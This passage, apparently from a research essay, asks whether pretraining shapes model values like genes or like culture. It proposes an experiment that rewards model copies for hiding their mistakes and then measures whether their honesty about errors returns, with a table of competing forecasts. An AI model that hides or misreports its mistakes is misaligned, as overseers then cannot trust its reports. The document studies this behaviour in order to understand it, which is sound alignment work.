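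These differences are good reasons not to trust a forecast just because it fits a human case, but the cases can still suggest experiments. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats comparisons with child development as a source of hypotheses. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) offers for consideration the idea of bringing up a model somewhat like a child, with values present from the start and lessons in a deliberate order. Tice and colleagues' results support teaching values before post-training, but they don't show that this teaching must start early.

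People have also argued about whether human evolution can help predict the pace of AI progress. Quintin Pope argues that if we understand why human abilities increased suddenly, and AI development lacks that mechanism, forecasters have no reason to cite evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap". Pope is right that a forecast needs a shared mechanism, but an experiment can be worth running without one.

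### An experiment to separate the forecasts

The two mappings disagree most clearly about what happens after a reward stops. To test them, researchers could teach two copies of a model to admit mistakes, giving one copy documents about admitting mistakes throughout pretraining and the other the same documents only in fine-tuning. They would then reward both copies for hiding mistakes until each hid them 90% of the time. After stopping the reward, they would train both on unrelated text and measure how often each admitted mistakes again.

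| Forecast | After the reward stops |
|---|---|
| Pretraining is like genes | The copy taught in pretraining drifts back more |
| Pretraining is like culture | Neither copy drifts back much |
| Only amount, recency, strength and sampling matter | The copy taught in fine-tuning drifts back more, because it learned more recently |

Even if both copies get the same number of documents, one may admit mistakes more often than the other before the reward begins, which would give it a head start. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment, adjusting the number of documents so that both copies start at the same rate. They would also need several runs of each version to rule out chance. This could take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, but much smaller models would do for a first attempt.

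Brennan and colleagues have proposed a related experiment that would train an open language model on human judgments and on task success in both orders, vary the length of each stage, and compare training with and without replay. Adding replay to the experiment on admitting mistakes would show whether a tendency from pretraining lasts because it came first or because later training keeps refreshing it. Another group of copies could be given a written rule against hiding mistakes but rewarded for hiding them, which would finally test whether the reward or the rule prevails.
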